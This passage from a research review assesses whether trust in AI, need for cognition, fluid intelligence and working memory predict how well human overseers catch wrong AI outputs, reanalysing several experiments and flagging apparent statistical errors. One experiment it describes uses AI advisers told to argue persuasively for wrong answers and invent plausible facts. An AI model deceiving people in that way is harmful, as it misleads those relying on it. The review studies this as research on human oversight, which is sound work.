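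Applying the ratios directly to the raw percentages would also be a mistake, because the models estimate the effect for a given person on a given puzzle, which makes their odds ratios larger than those from group averages. In Study 1, accuracies of 71.0% and 31.5% give an odds ratio of about 5, while the model gives about 14. The table below instead applies the percentage changes to Study 1's raw gap of about 40 points. It assumes that each trait has the same size of effect whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

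| Trait | Odds ratio per standard deviation (95% interval) | Change in the gap | Gap for someone one SD below average | Gap for someone one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.81 (2.36 to 3.34) | +37% | 26 points | 52 points |
| Need for cognition | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | −7% | 42 points | 37 points |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.83) | −13% | 44 points | 35 points |

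Trust appears to matter a great deal and the other two traits rather little. The effect of need for cognition has a confidence interval from a 1% to a 13% reduction, and its p-value of .032 is only just below the usual .05 threshold.

### Trust in AI

Trust was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people with higher trust opened the chatbot more often (odds ratio 1.64) and were much more likely to follow it when it was wrong (odds ratio 3.47). In Study 2, they were more likely to follow its advice with or without a time limit (odds ratio about 2.5). In the pooled data, they had higher odds of surrendering rather than offloading (odds ratio 4.36).

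But the Study 2 result combines right and wrong advice. People who trust the chatbot follow it, as expected, but the published trait results don't show that distrustful people are better at telling good advice from bad. They may just reject advice more readily, which an employer can change with instructions.

A small gap between the two kinds of trial also isn't necessarily good, because somebody who never opens the chatbot has no gap at all. Shaw and Nave call people who used it once or never "Independents", and those who used it at least twice "AI-Users". In Study 2, when there was no time limit, Independents got 51.5% of the puzzles right. AI-Users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which averages to almost the same score.

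AI-Users and Independents scored about the same only because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If it had been wrong one time in 20 and everybody had behaved the same way, AI-Users would have scored about 77% and Independents still about 51%. By the same reasoning, the chatbot in Study 1 would have had to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time before access to it lowered average accuracy. Nave accepted on the Capitol Forum call that it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. An employer might still prefer Independents where a missed error would do serious harm, since they got about half of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. But because the chatbot was wrong so often, the experiment makes distrust look less harmful than it would be in most jobs.

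The comparison between these two groups also seems to contain a statistical mistake. AI-Users scored higher on trust than Independents, 4.44 against 3.45, and Shaw and Nave tested the difference with 2,269 degrees of freedom. Their tests for the other two traits have more than 2,400. Degrees of freedom roughly count the independent observations, and a comparison of 485 people can have at most 483. The most likely explanation is that they counted each person once for every puzzle answered with access to the chatbot, which would give 2,910 observations.

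The standard errors also suggest this. If the reported standard error on the reasoning test was calculated from 315 AI-Users, it implies a standard deviation of only 0.7 questions out of 13, which is implausibly small. The standard deviation would be a more plausible 1.7 if each person's six trials were counted as separate observations.

Counting people correctly would reduce the test statistic for trust from 15 to about 6, which is still very strong evidence of a difference. For need for cognition, the statistic would fall from about 6.2 to 2.5, and the p-value would rise from below one in a billion to about .01. The differences themselves would stay at about 0.6 standard deviations for trust and 0.2 for need for cognition. The error need not affect the odds ratios above, because Shaw and Nave estimated those with models that allow for repeated answers from the same person.

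A more serious problem for an employer is that participants rated their trust only after the puzzles. Those who had solved a puzzle and seen the chatbot get it wrong had a reason to lower their rating that those who accepted the wrong answer lacked. Trust scores would then correlate with over-reliance even if everyone had trusted AI equally beforehand.

It is hard to judge how much this matters. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that without feedback most people do not realize how bad an adviser is, so most participants in Studies 1 and 2 probably did not revise their opinion much. But those who did notice are the ones who rejected the wrong answers, and they could account for a good part of the correlation. So 2.81 may be a poor guide to what trust propensity would predict if it were measured at hiring.

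### Need for cognition

In Study 1, people who scored higher on need for cognition were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (odds ratio 1.86) and opened it less often (0.65). But when they did open it and got a wrong answer, they were not reliably less likely to follow it (0.74, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.51). Part of their advantage may therefore have come from not opening the chatbot. An overseer doesn't have that option, because the job is to look at what the AI has produced.

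Dolan (2026) wrote in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* that people high in need for cognition recognised and rejected wrong outputs more often. Study 1 did not show this, but it could easily have missed such an effect. Each of the 238 participants had three or four questions on which the AI was wrong, and they consulted it about half the time, so the result is based on roughly 440 decisions, of which about 90 were rejections. The resulting interval is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a modest harm.

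Need for cognition also did not predict following advice in Study 2, but the outcome there was different because it combined right and wrong advice. People with good judgment would follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which could leave the total unchanged. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that thoughtful people are generally more resistant to AI, but it leaves open whether they are better at telling right advice from wrong.

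The pooled analysis does favour Dolan's reading. When people consulted a wrong chatbot, higher need for cognition was associated with lower odds of surrendering rather than offloading (odds ratio 0.46). This effect is substantial and lies well within Study 1's interval. But offloading required people to solve the puzzle correctly as well as reject the chatbot's answer, and people who enjoy thinking have probably had more practice at puzzles. Study 3 has no published trait results of its own, so the paper doesn't show whether the effect appeared in each study or came mostly from one.

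Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition were the most resistant to persuasion by an adviser. The advisers argued for both true and false answers, so resisting was sometimes a mistake.

Crude measurement might explain some of the inconsistency. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition with only five items. Short scales can have high internal consistency; in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a three-item scale for the same trait scored .88 among 455 people. But people will give similar answers to three nearly identical questions, even if those questions cover only a small part of the trait. With a longer questionnaire, the effect might be somewhat larger than 7%.

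### Fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence had one of the strongest results in Study 1. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about three-quarters lower odds of following wrong advice (odds ratio 0.23). In Study 2, fluid intelligence predicted neither whether people used the chatbot nor how often they followed its advice overall. AI-Users and Independents had almost identical average scores, 6.12 and 6.16.

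As with need for cognition, the Study 2 result does not rule out better discernment, and the pooled data again show less surrender relative to offloading (odds ratio 0.37). The pattern has a simpler explanation, though. A weak reasoner can copy the chatbot's correct answer as easily as a strong one can, but only someone who can solve the puzzle will get it right when the chatbot is wrong. Fluid intelligence would therefore narrow the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect chatbot answers even if strong and weak reasoners were equally inclined to believe the chatbot.

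Study 1 has the data to test this, because the 121 people without a chatbot took the same reasoning test. If their scores predicted unaided accuracy just as strongly, the "protection" would be ordinary skill at puzzles. The main text does not report that comparison.

The reason clever people catch more errors matters to an employer, because their advantage should depend on whether reasoning is enough to expose the error. Reasoning is enough to solve the bat-and-ball problem. It would not have helped Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, who had to know facts such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. They got 27.5% of such questions right without AI advice or money at stake, and only 9.2% with the advice. A wrong dosage or an invented legal precedent is more like the turtle question, since the overseer has to know the fact or look it up.

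Effort may also confound the result. Someone who wants to finish quickly will accept the chatbot's answer and rush the timed reasoning test, so accepting its answers would go with lower test scores even if ability made no difference. Applicants who want the job will try hard on the test whatever their habits at work, so the relation might disappear among them.

### From puzzles to oversight jobs

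Shaw pointed out on the Capitol Forum call that participants needed only a little verification to discover that the chatbot was wrong, which makes the puzzles a good test of whether people bother to check. But many overseers find checking difficult even when they are willing to do it. A claims officer may need an hour and three phone calls to check, and enjoying effortful thought does not give the officer more time.

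The chatbot was also optional, which Shaw regards as essential for studying cognitive surrender. He told Dolan that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult one. The ready-made answer is more realistic for oversight. Marcoccia and colleagues tested both designs and found the main effect in each. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% with no money at stake, and from 39% to 7% when there was money at stake. So people defer to AI answers even when they didn't ask for them, but these experiments did not examine which people do so most.

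There appears to be no published replication that measures the same three traits, and no later version of Shaw and Nave's preprint, which is dated 11 January 2026. The evidence that a chatbot's wrong answers lower average accuracy is much stronger. The effect was large in all three studies, and Marcoccia and colleagues found something similar with different questions and a different AI. Shaw told Dolan that the next step is field studies in medicine, law and education.

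## Need for cognition and trust in other studies

Other researchers have measured need for cognition or trust in people using AI advice about meals, loans, computer code and trivia. In most of these studies, need for cognition made only a small difference, sometimes for the worse. Trust predicts reliance better, but mainly when researchers ask about it after people have used the system. People who trust the system more tend to accept more of both its right and wrong outputs.

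### Interfaces that make people think first

Later papers often cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as the source of the idea that need for cognition protects against over-reliance. In the study, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but a quarter of the time it suggested replacing a harmless ingredient instead of the main source of carbohydrate.

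Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. On the meals the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 8% with an immediate suggestion, and 27% with a forcing design.

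Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants four items from the need for cognition questionnaire and split them into two groups at the median score. The table shows how often each group rejected the AI's choice of ingredient. The rejection rates for correct suggestions and the sensitivities (d′) are rough calculations from the published averages.

| | Rejected wrong suggestions | Rejected right suggestions | d′ |
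|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, immediate suggestion | 23% | 15% | 0.3 |
| High scorers, forcing design | 43% | 19% | 0.7 |
| Low scorers, immediate suggestion | 50% | 43% | 0.2 |
| Low scorers, forcing design | 63% | 50% | 0.3 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance significantly among high scorers but not among low scorers, and Buçinca and colleagues concluded that high scorers benefited more. However, they tested each group separately and did not report a test of the difference between the groups. Over-reliance fell by 20 percentage points among high scorers (95% interval about 7 to 33) and by 13 among low scorers (about −4 to 30), with both intervals calculated from the published test statistics. The 7-point difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −14 to 28.

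High scorers also copied the AI's mistakes more often than low scorers, with either kind of interface. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people low in need for cognition over-rely more, which is the opposite of this result.

That does not make the low scorers better overseers. With an immediate suggestion, they also rejected 43% of the right ones, and their sensitivity was no higher. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they usually picked another wrong ingredient, so they ended up with the right one only 9% of the time, compared with 8% for high scorers. Some of them were probably careless. Across all meals, high scorers with an immediate suggestion identified the right ingredient 66% of the time and low scorers 45%, largely because high scorers took the AI's advice when it was good.

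If the differences in the last column are real, need for cognition helps most when the interface gives people a reason to think carefully. Hiring for the trait might help little if the AI's answer appears at the top of every file.

### Loans and job applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, found no benefit from need for cognition. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. Most participants saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and many of them also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The prediction was right for five of the eight loans. Participants filled in the six-item need for cognition scale before they started, which is when an employer would use it.

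High scorers' odds of a correct decision were 1.03 times those of low scorers, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.25. If low scorers were right 60% of the time, high scorers could have been from about 4 percentage points worse to 5 points better. The result was also not significant when the analysis used the full range of scores instead of splitting them into two halves. High scorers did not find the decisions any easier.

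This is good evidence against a large effect on accuracy, but Cau and Spano did not test whether the trait affected over-reliance in this experiment. Someone who followed the AI more often, as Buçinca and colleagues' high scorers did, would have done better on the five loans the AI got right and worse on the three it got wrong. These gains and losses would mostly have cancelled out in the total score.

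Cau and Spano did look at over-reliance in an earlier experiment with job applications, in which people could request explanations. Again, they found no difference between people with high and low need for cognition. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. On the hard mazes, need for cognition did not change how explanations affected over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that these mazes were so hard that even people who like thinking gave up and followed the AI.

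In a reanalysis of the loan and job experiments, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) did find an effect. It examined how 242 of the participants responded when the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence. Some participants had seen how much each fact about the applicant, such as credit history, contributed to the prediction. Others had seen a more general account, such as a rule the AI tended to follow. Strangely, the case-specific explanation made low scorers copy the AI's mistakes less and high scorers copy them more.

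Perhaps people who enjoy thinking are more likely to read a detailed explanation and be convinced by it. But the finding rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of .041. The interaction has an odds ratio of 5.16, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 25. The published percentages also don't seem to fit the published model. According to the text, low scorers who saw the general account copied the AI 28% of the time, while the model's coefficients imply about 81%. The result supports little more than testing explanations on the people who will use them.

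### Students and persistently wrong advisers

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) had 50 computing students solve 14 Python problems with a chatbot. The researchers wrote flawed recommendations for six of the problems, with errors such as a wrong loop condition or a missing bracket. Need for cognition correlated at .37 with appropriate reliance, the share of all recommendations that a student correctly accepted or rejected. With 50 students, the 95% confidence interval is about .10 to .59.

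The benefit came from accepting good advice. Need for cognition correlated at −.31 with under-reliance (interval about −.54 to −.04) but had no significant correlation with over-reliance. This agrees with the meal experiment, where high scorers also rejected far fewer right suggestions. An organisation that wants fewer needless rejections might value this, but most people would expect a different benefit from hiring overseers who like to think.

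The study by Pitts and colleagues is too small to show that need for cognition has no effect on over-reliance. With 50 students, a correlation of −.25 would not have been significant. Each student's over-reliance score was also probably unreliable, because it depended on only six problems. The researchers compared six prior measures with three outcomes, so we would expect about one of the 18 correlations to be significant by chance even if none of the measures were related to the outcomes.

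Their scale was also narrower than need for cognition, because its five items covered only whether students enjoyed thinking about programming, for example by exploring different solutions. Students who enjoy programming are usually better at it, and self-rated programming knowledge predicted appropriate reliance as well as the scale did (.37) and under-reliance better (−.44). The published correlations don't show whether enjoying programming would still predict appropriate reliance among students with equal knowledge.

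The study by Jones and colleagues of advisers that could be wrong every time is much larger. After the conversations in three of their experiments, participants (more than 600 in total) completed a ten-part questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, one part of which measures need for cognition. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that part were persuaded 3.9 percentage points less often (interval roughly 1 to 7 points). The p-value was .005, but it rose to .054 when they corrected for testing all ten parts. The corresponding effect on how far people's confidence moved remained significant after the correction.

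By comparison, feedback made people 27 points less likely to follow the always-wrong adviser, about seven times the effect of one standard deviation of need for cognition.

Jones and colleagues also asked people how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. People who rated their knowledge higher answered more questions correctly at first, but they were no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that being willing to think carefully about an argument may protect people better than knowing the subject. Pitts and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. One difference between the studies is that students working on the Python problems could see the flawed code and recognise a familiar mistake. Jones and colleagues' advisers, in contrast, were told to argue as persuasively as possible and could invent plausible facts to answer objections.

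### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different outcomes. Suppose that Jones and colleagues' estimate holds for loans and that high scorers resist only bad advice. The averages of the upper and lower halves of a bell curve are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, so high scorers would follow wrong predictions about 6 percentage points less often. Three of Cau and Spano's eight predictions were wrong, so high scorers' overall accuracy would be only about 2 points higher. That difference is well within the interval Cau and Spano found, and their experiment could not have detected an effect of this size.

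The tasks also differed in how much careful thinking could help people find errors. People could find the overlooked rice or potatoes in a picture of a meal, or the error in faulty code, but a loan file does not contain the outcome of the loan, so somebody could think hard about a misleading file and still be wrong. Cau and Spano suggest a related explanation in which differences between high and low scorers may shrink as tasks become more complex. If either explanation is right, need for cognition will matter most for overseers whose cases show visible signs of error.

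Careless participants may account for some of the positive results, because people who rush through an online study may also say they dislike hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, but they kept anyone who did so on up to 55% of the questions. Cau and Spano kept only people who passed all five attention checks and found no effect. It is unclear whether the large difference in accuracy in the meal experiment would remain under the stricter rule.

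Cau and Spano suspected that high and low scorers differ only when the interface forces people to think, but the evidence is mixed. They cite a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw explanations without any recommendation, and those high in need for cognition learned more from them. Cau and Spano's own job application experiment made people request explanations, which counts as a forcing design, but found no difference between high and low scorers.

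These findings are compatible with need for cognition having a small benefit that depends on the task and the interface. No study here shows that need for cognition scores measured before hiring predict how many errors an overseer will catch.

### Three things a trust questionnaire can measure

Automation researchers measure trust propensity, which people bring to a system, and current trust, which they form by using it. They also measure complacency potential, which is a person's general tendency to monitor automated systems less closely than the systems' error rates warrant.

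*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt and colleagues, 2019) presents a ten-item scale of how prone people are to complacency about automation, developed with 475 online workers. The items formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce one's workload and the other about whether automation needs monitoring. Only the monitoring items predicted complacency, with a correlation of about .42, and they predicted it better than a general measure of trust propensity did.

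However, the complacency was hypothetical, because participants described what they would do and nobody observed them monitoring anything. People who write that automation needs little attention will naturally also say they would pay it little attention. The scale might be useful for finding out which existing staff think monitoring is a waste of time, if they can answer anonymously, but applicants for a monitoring job could easily guess the right answers.

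### Trust before and after using the system

How strongly trust is related to reliance depends heavily on when people are asked. Before the Python problems, Pitts and colleagues asked students how dependable they thought AI was for programming. The answers did not significantly predict over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance. After the problems, the researchers asked how much the students trusted the chatbot they had just used, and those answers correlated at .44 with over-reliance (interval about .19 to .64).

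A correlation of .44 between trust and over-reliance means that trust accounts for about 19% of the variance in over-reliance (.44 squared is .19). The rest comes from other factors, including measurement error. An employer who knew every overseer's current level of trust would still often be wrong about which of two people was more likely to accept a bad output.

Measures of trust propensity have also predicted poorly in other studies. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which propensity did not predict reliance on AI, but Pitts and colleagues cite another in which more trusting students followed AI advice more. Pitts and colleagues' own prior measure did not capture propensity alone, since most computing students have already used AI tools and will have answered partly from experience.

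Trust may predict reliance better when measured afterwards because people's current trust influences what they do. But, as with Shaw and Nave's trust scores, people who caught the chatbot's errors may have lowered their ratings in response. If so, an employer could not improve error detection by hiring distrustful people.

Srinivasan and Thomason avoided much of this problem. They recruited 60 laypeople to answer science questions and 20 doctors to diagnose patients from their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's prediction, and then made a final decision. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason then looked at whether this rating predicted the next decision.

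When people initially disagreed with the AI, those with higher trust were more likely to switch to its answer. Everyone had already learned whether the AI had been right on earlier problems, so the result does not depend on some people missing its errors. But trust was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused people to switch. Someone who is generally deferential could both report high trust and follow the AI.

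Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of .80 to .95 between trust and switching, which can't be compared with the .44 from Pitts and colleagues. The higher figures come from grouping decisions by trust rating, calculating how often people switched at each rating, and correlating those rates with the ratings. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so if switching rises smoothly from one rating to the next, the correlation is near 1 even if trust poorly predicts any single decision. The analysis also mixes differences between people with changes in one person's trust, so it doesn't show that applicants with low trust would stay less reliant than their colleagues.

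People can also follow advice that they say they distrust. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants received feedback after every conversation, and those with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The adviser still persuaded them on 61% of the final questions, which they had been unsure about. An overseer who is unsure about a case may likewise accept an output for lack of a better idea, even if they distrust the system.

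### Why low trust is not a virtue

In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors made different mistakes depending on how much they trusted the AI. They switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor had initially disagreed with the AI, so each rejected correct diagnosis left the patient with a wrong one.

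In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar pattern among 199 people who answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could check the answers anywhere on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Afterward, they rated their trust in chatbots as a source of information.

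| Effect of one standard deviation more trust | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Accepting the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Accepting the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.0 (1.4 to 3.0) |
| Answering correctly, over all questions | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.2) |

Trust raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so the two effects cancelled out. In signal detection terms, people with less trust mostly had a lower threshold for rejecting answers. These figures show no sign that they were much better at telling good answers from bad.

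People with higher trust were much less likely to visit an ordinary website. The habit was very stable, with 82 people checking such sites for all six questions and 63 for none. But people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results are confusing, so checking would probably help more on other questions. Still, an employer who hired people for their readiness to check would also have to give them reliable sources.

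The effects cancelled out because the chatbot was wrong half the time. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an average overseer accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the odds ratios above hold, an overseer with one standard deviation less trust would accept about 92% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Average trust | One standard deviation less |
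|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 50) | 20 | 12 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 48 | 79 |
| d′ | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The less trusting overseer stops about 8 more errors but makes 31 more needless rejections, roughly four for each extra error stopped. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. But since sensitivity barely differs between the two overseers, the employer could probably get much the same result by telling the more trusting one to reject at a lower level of doubt.

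Two studies give more support to hiring sceptics. In Pitts and colleagues' data, higher trust after the task was associated with more over-reliance but not significantly with under-reliance, and students with lower trust had higher appropriate reliance (a correlation of −.30). Buçinca and colleagues also found that trust correlated with accepting wrong ingredient choices but not with accepting right ones. These results may not mean that less trusting people have better judgement, because both studies asked about trust in the particular AI after people had used it, and those who spotted its errors had good reason to trust it less. Yazan and colleagues asked about chatbots in general, and Srinivasan and Thomason told everyone about the errors, and in both of those studies low trust had a clear downside.

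Knowledge of AI may be a better criterion for choosing overseers than distrust of it. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven AI and chatbot terms. Participants whose familiarity was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong (interval 1.1 to 2.1), and they did not do significantly worse when it was right. But this is one result from a self-rated scale, and Pitts and colleagues found no significant link between AI literacy and any kind of reliance.

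The chatbot's tone also mattered in Yazan and colleagues' study. Half of the participants used a chatbot that included emojis and called each question amazing, and they had about twice the odds of accepting its wrong answers as the other half. One standard deviation more trust had about the same effect. The interval for the effect of tone is wide, from 1.1 to 3.9, but it costs an employer far less to change a chatbot's tone than to change staff.

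Current trust may be more useful for managing overseers than for choosing them. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI respond to each person's latest trust rating. When the rating was below 5, the AI added reasons in favour of its answer, and when it was above 8, the AI added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31%, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. Giving the same explanations all the time worked less well. The system had to ask people to rate their trust, because attempts to infer it from their behaviour were not accurate enough.

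### What each measure predicts

| Measure | What it predicted | How strongly | How consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Resistance to AI persuasion, whether the advice was right or wrong (Jones and colleagues); fewer rejections of right advice (Pitts and colleagues) | 3.9 points per standard deviation; correlation of −.31 | Poorly. Cau and Spano found no effect on accuracy, and high scorers copied more errors in the study by Buçinca and colleagues |
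| Trust propensity, or trust before using the system | No kind of reliance among Pitts and colleagues' students | No significant correlation | Mostly no effect, in a few studies |
| Current trust, or trust after use | Acceptance of wrong outputs, and often of right ones too | Correlation of .44 with over-reliance (Pitts and colleagues); about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer per standard deviation (Yazan and colleagues) | Well for wrong outputs, less well for right ones |
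| Complacency potential (monitoring items) | What people said they would do in a hypothetical case | Correlation of about .42 | One study, with no observed behaviour |

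## Fluid intelligence, working memory and attention in monitoring work

Tests of mental ability have predicted performance in monitoring work better than questionnaires about trust or the enjoyment of thinking. When people supervise simulated drones or choose targets with a computer's help, those with better working memory usually perform better. But most of these studies used military tasks that have little in common with reading an AI's report. We also know much less about who stays alert when errors are rare.

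### How ability could help an overseer

Suppose an AI recommends that an insurer pay £4,200 for water damage. According to the file, the loss was £5,000, the customer bears the first £500, and the policy pays at most £4,000 per incident. To catch the error, a claims officer has to keep these figures in mind, work out that the insurer owes £4,000, and notice that the AI recommended a different amount.

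Fluid intelligence should help the officer reach the right answer independently. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while processing it, should help the officer keep that answer in mind while reading the AI's argument for a different one. Attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it when necessary, should help the officer keep checking carefully on the fortieth file of the afternoon, after 39 correct recommendations.

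### The Air Force meta-analysis

The US Air Force is interested in these abilities because more and more of its jobs consist of supervising automated systems. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), written for the Air Force's research laboratory, pooled correlations from earlier studies, giving more weight to larger samples. It looked separately at overall performance with automated help, at monitoring (for example, in vigilance tests) and at multitasking, which matters to anyone who oversees several AI agents at once.

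| Characteristic | Overall performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | .40 | .42 |
| Attentional control | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions) | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

(The sentence in which Brady and colleagues give the monitoring figure for fluid intelligence mentions multitasking instead, apparently by mistake. It stands under the monitoring heading, and the multitasking figure appears separately.)

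A correlation of .40 is respectable for a selection test. It means that about 63 of every 100 people who score above the median on fluid intelligence would also monitor better than the median person. But vigilance tests don't necessarily involve automation, and Brady and colleagues found no studies that related fluid intelligence to overall performance with an automated system. Its value to an overseer is therefore inferred from similar tasks.

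Spatial ability, such as mentally rotating a cube, correlated most strongly with overall performance, at .52. That makes sense if the job is to follow vehicles on a map, but spatial ability seems unlikely to help someone check a contract.

The figures for attentional control are less useful than they look because they come from questionnaires, on which an applicant can claim to have excellent concentration. Clemson University's *Our latest paper is now published in Human Factors* describes new objective tests that take three minutes each. The paper argues that attentional control may explain performance differences that researchers usually attribute to working memory.

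An employer probably gains little from testing several of these abilities, since people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. If tests of fluid intelligence and working memory correlate at .60 (an assumed figure), the best combination of the two would raise the correlation with monitoring performance only from .40 to .41.

### Personality and trust

Conscientious people did better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking, where every study found a negative correlation. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people pay too much attention to detail and insist on doing things they could leave to the machine. They cite a 2017 study by Lin in which more conscientious people relied less on automation under a high workload, made more mistakes and missed more tasks. A careful person may therefore be well suited to checking one stream of outputs but not to supervising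 a dozen agents.

These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for conscientiousness and overall performance runs from .08 to .42, and the interval for extraversion runs from −.44 to .36, which includes moderate correlations in either direction. Many of the original studies measured personality with very short questionnaires and did not report the questionnaires' reliability, so the true correlations may be stronger.

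Brady and colleagues report a positive correlation of .31 between proneness to boredom and performance, which would mean that easily bored people do better. This looks like an error, because they explain the result by citing evidence that such people have trouble sustaining attention. They may have lost a minus sign, or some studies may have scored the questionnaire in reverse.

For trust in automation, Brady and colleagues used only studies that asked people how much they trusted a system. They left out traits covered by earlier reviews such as *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated moderately with trust. People who expected automated systems to perform almost perfectly also trusted automation more, although that finding comes from a single group of researchers. A tendency to see any system as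 either flawless or broken had almost no relation to trust.

None of this shows who will trust a system too much. Brady and colleagues wanted to estimate which traits go with complacency but found too few comparable studies. That analysis would probably have been the most useful one for an employer choosing overseers.

### From simulators to careers

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments, and a correlation between a test and performance in a simulator session does not establish predictive validity. Research on air traffic controllers comes closer. *A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* combines 51 studies of 65,839 people and estimates a correlation of .37 between cognitive tests and success in training. Short-term working memory, processing speed and visual-spatial ability were among the better predictors. Meta-analyses of this type usually correct for measurement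 error, so an employer would observe a somewhat lower correlation. People who pass the training also may not do the job well for years. Still, the estimate is close to those from the simulators, which suggests that the simulator results are relevant outside the experiments.

Air traffic controllers, however, direct traffic themselves rather than just checking a machine's decisions. Supervising several autonomous vehicles at once is closer to oversight. *Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft* (2022), a review of earlier experiments, starts from the premise that the characteristics such a supervisor should have "remain unclear".

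### Working memory in simulated air defence

The evidence on working memory and automation depends heavily on one research group. Brady and colleagues cite four simulator studies that found a link between the two, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman co-wrote all four. The earliest, by de Visser and colleagues in 2010, found that people with greater working memory capacity used automation more effectively in a simulated air defence task.

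*Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from people who supervised several drones at once. Their performance depended on how much they had to do and on the quality of the messages they received, and the size of both effects varied with working memory. All four people who wrote the 2010 paper also worked on this one, so it may reuse some of the same data.

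McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, tested pairs of people on an air defence task with two levels of workload and an automated aid at three levels of reliability. The pair's average *spatial* working memory (memory for locations) predicted their performance better than other measures of working memory did. This is unsurprising because the task involved tracking enemy locations, but it is a reason to doubt that the .43 in the Air Force meta-analysis would hold for overseers who work with words.

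Several other factors mattered besides working memory. Pairs did better when they had good rapport and often told each other where the enemy was, and worse when they wrote more words. A reliable aid limited the harm from a heavy workload.

### A gene variant and automation bias

The most detailed evidence on how some people avoid automation bias comes from a genetic study. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) compared people with different variants of the DBH gene, which controls an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. The front of the brain uses both of these signalling chemicals in working memory. Parasuraman and colleagues expected people with low enzyme activity, and so relatively more dopamine, to cope better with wrong advice.

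From 795 people whose genes they had analysed, the researchers picked 50 with the variants for the lowest activity and 50 with the variants for the highest. Each participant saw a map with three enemy units and several friendly ones and had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the best artillery unit to attack it. Participants played 50 rounds alone, 50 with an aid that was always right, and then 200 in which the aid recommended the wrong pair 20% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances they needed to check the aid's recommendation.

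| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Imperfect aid, right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Imperfect aid, wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

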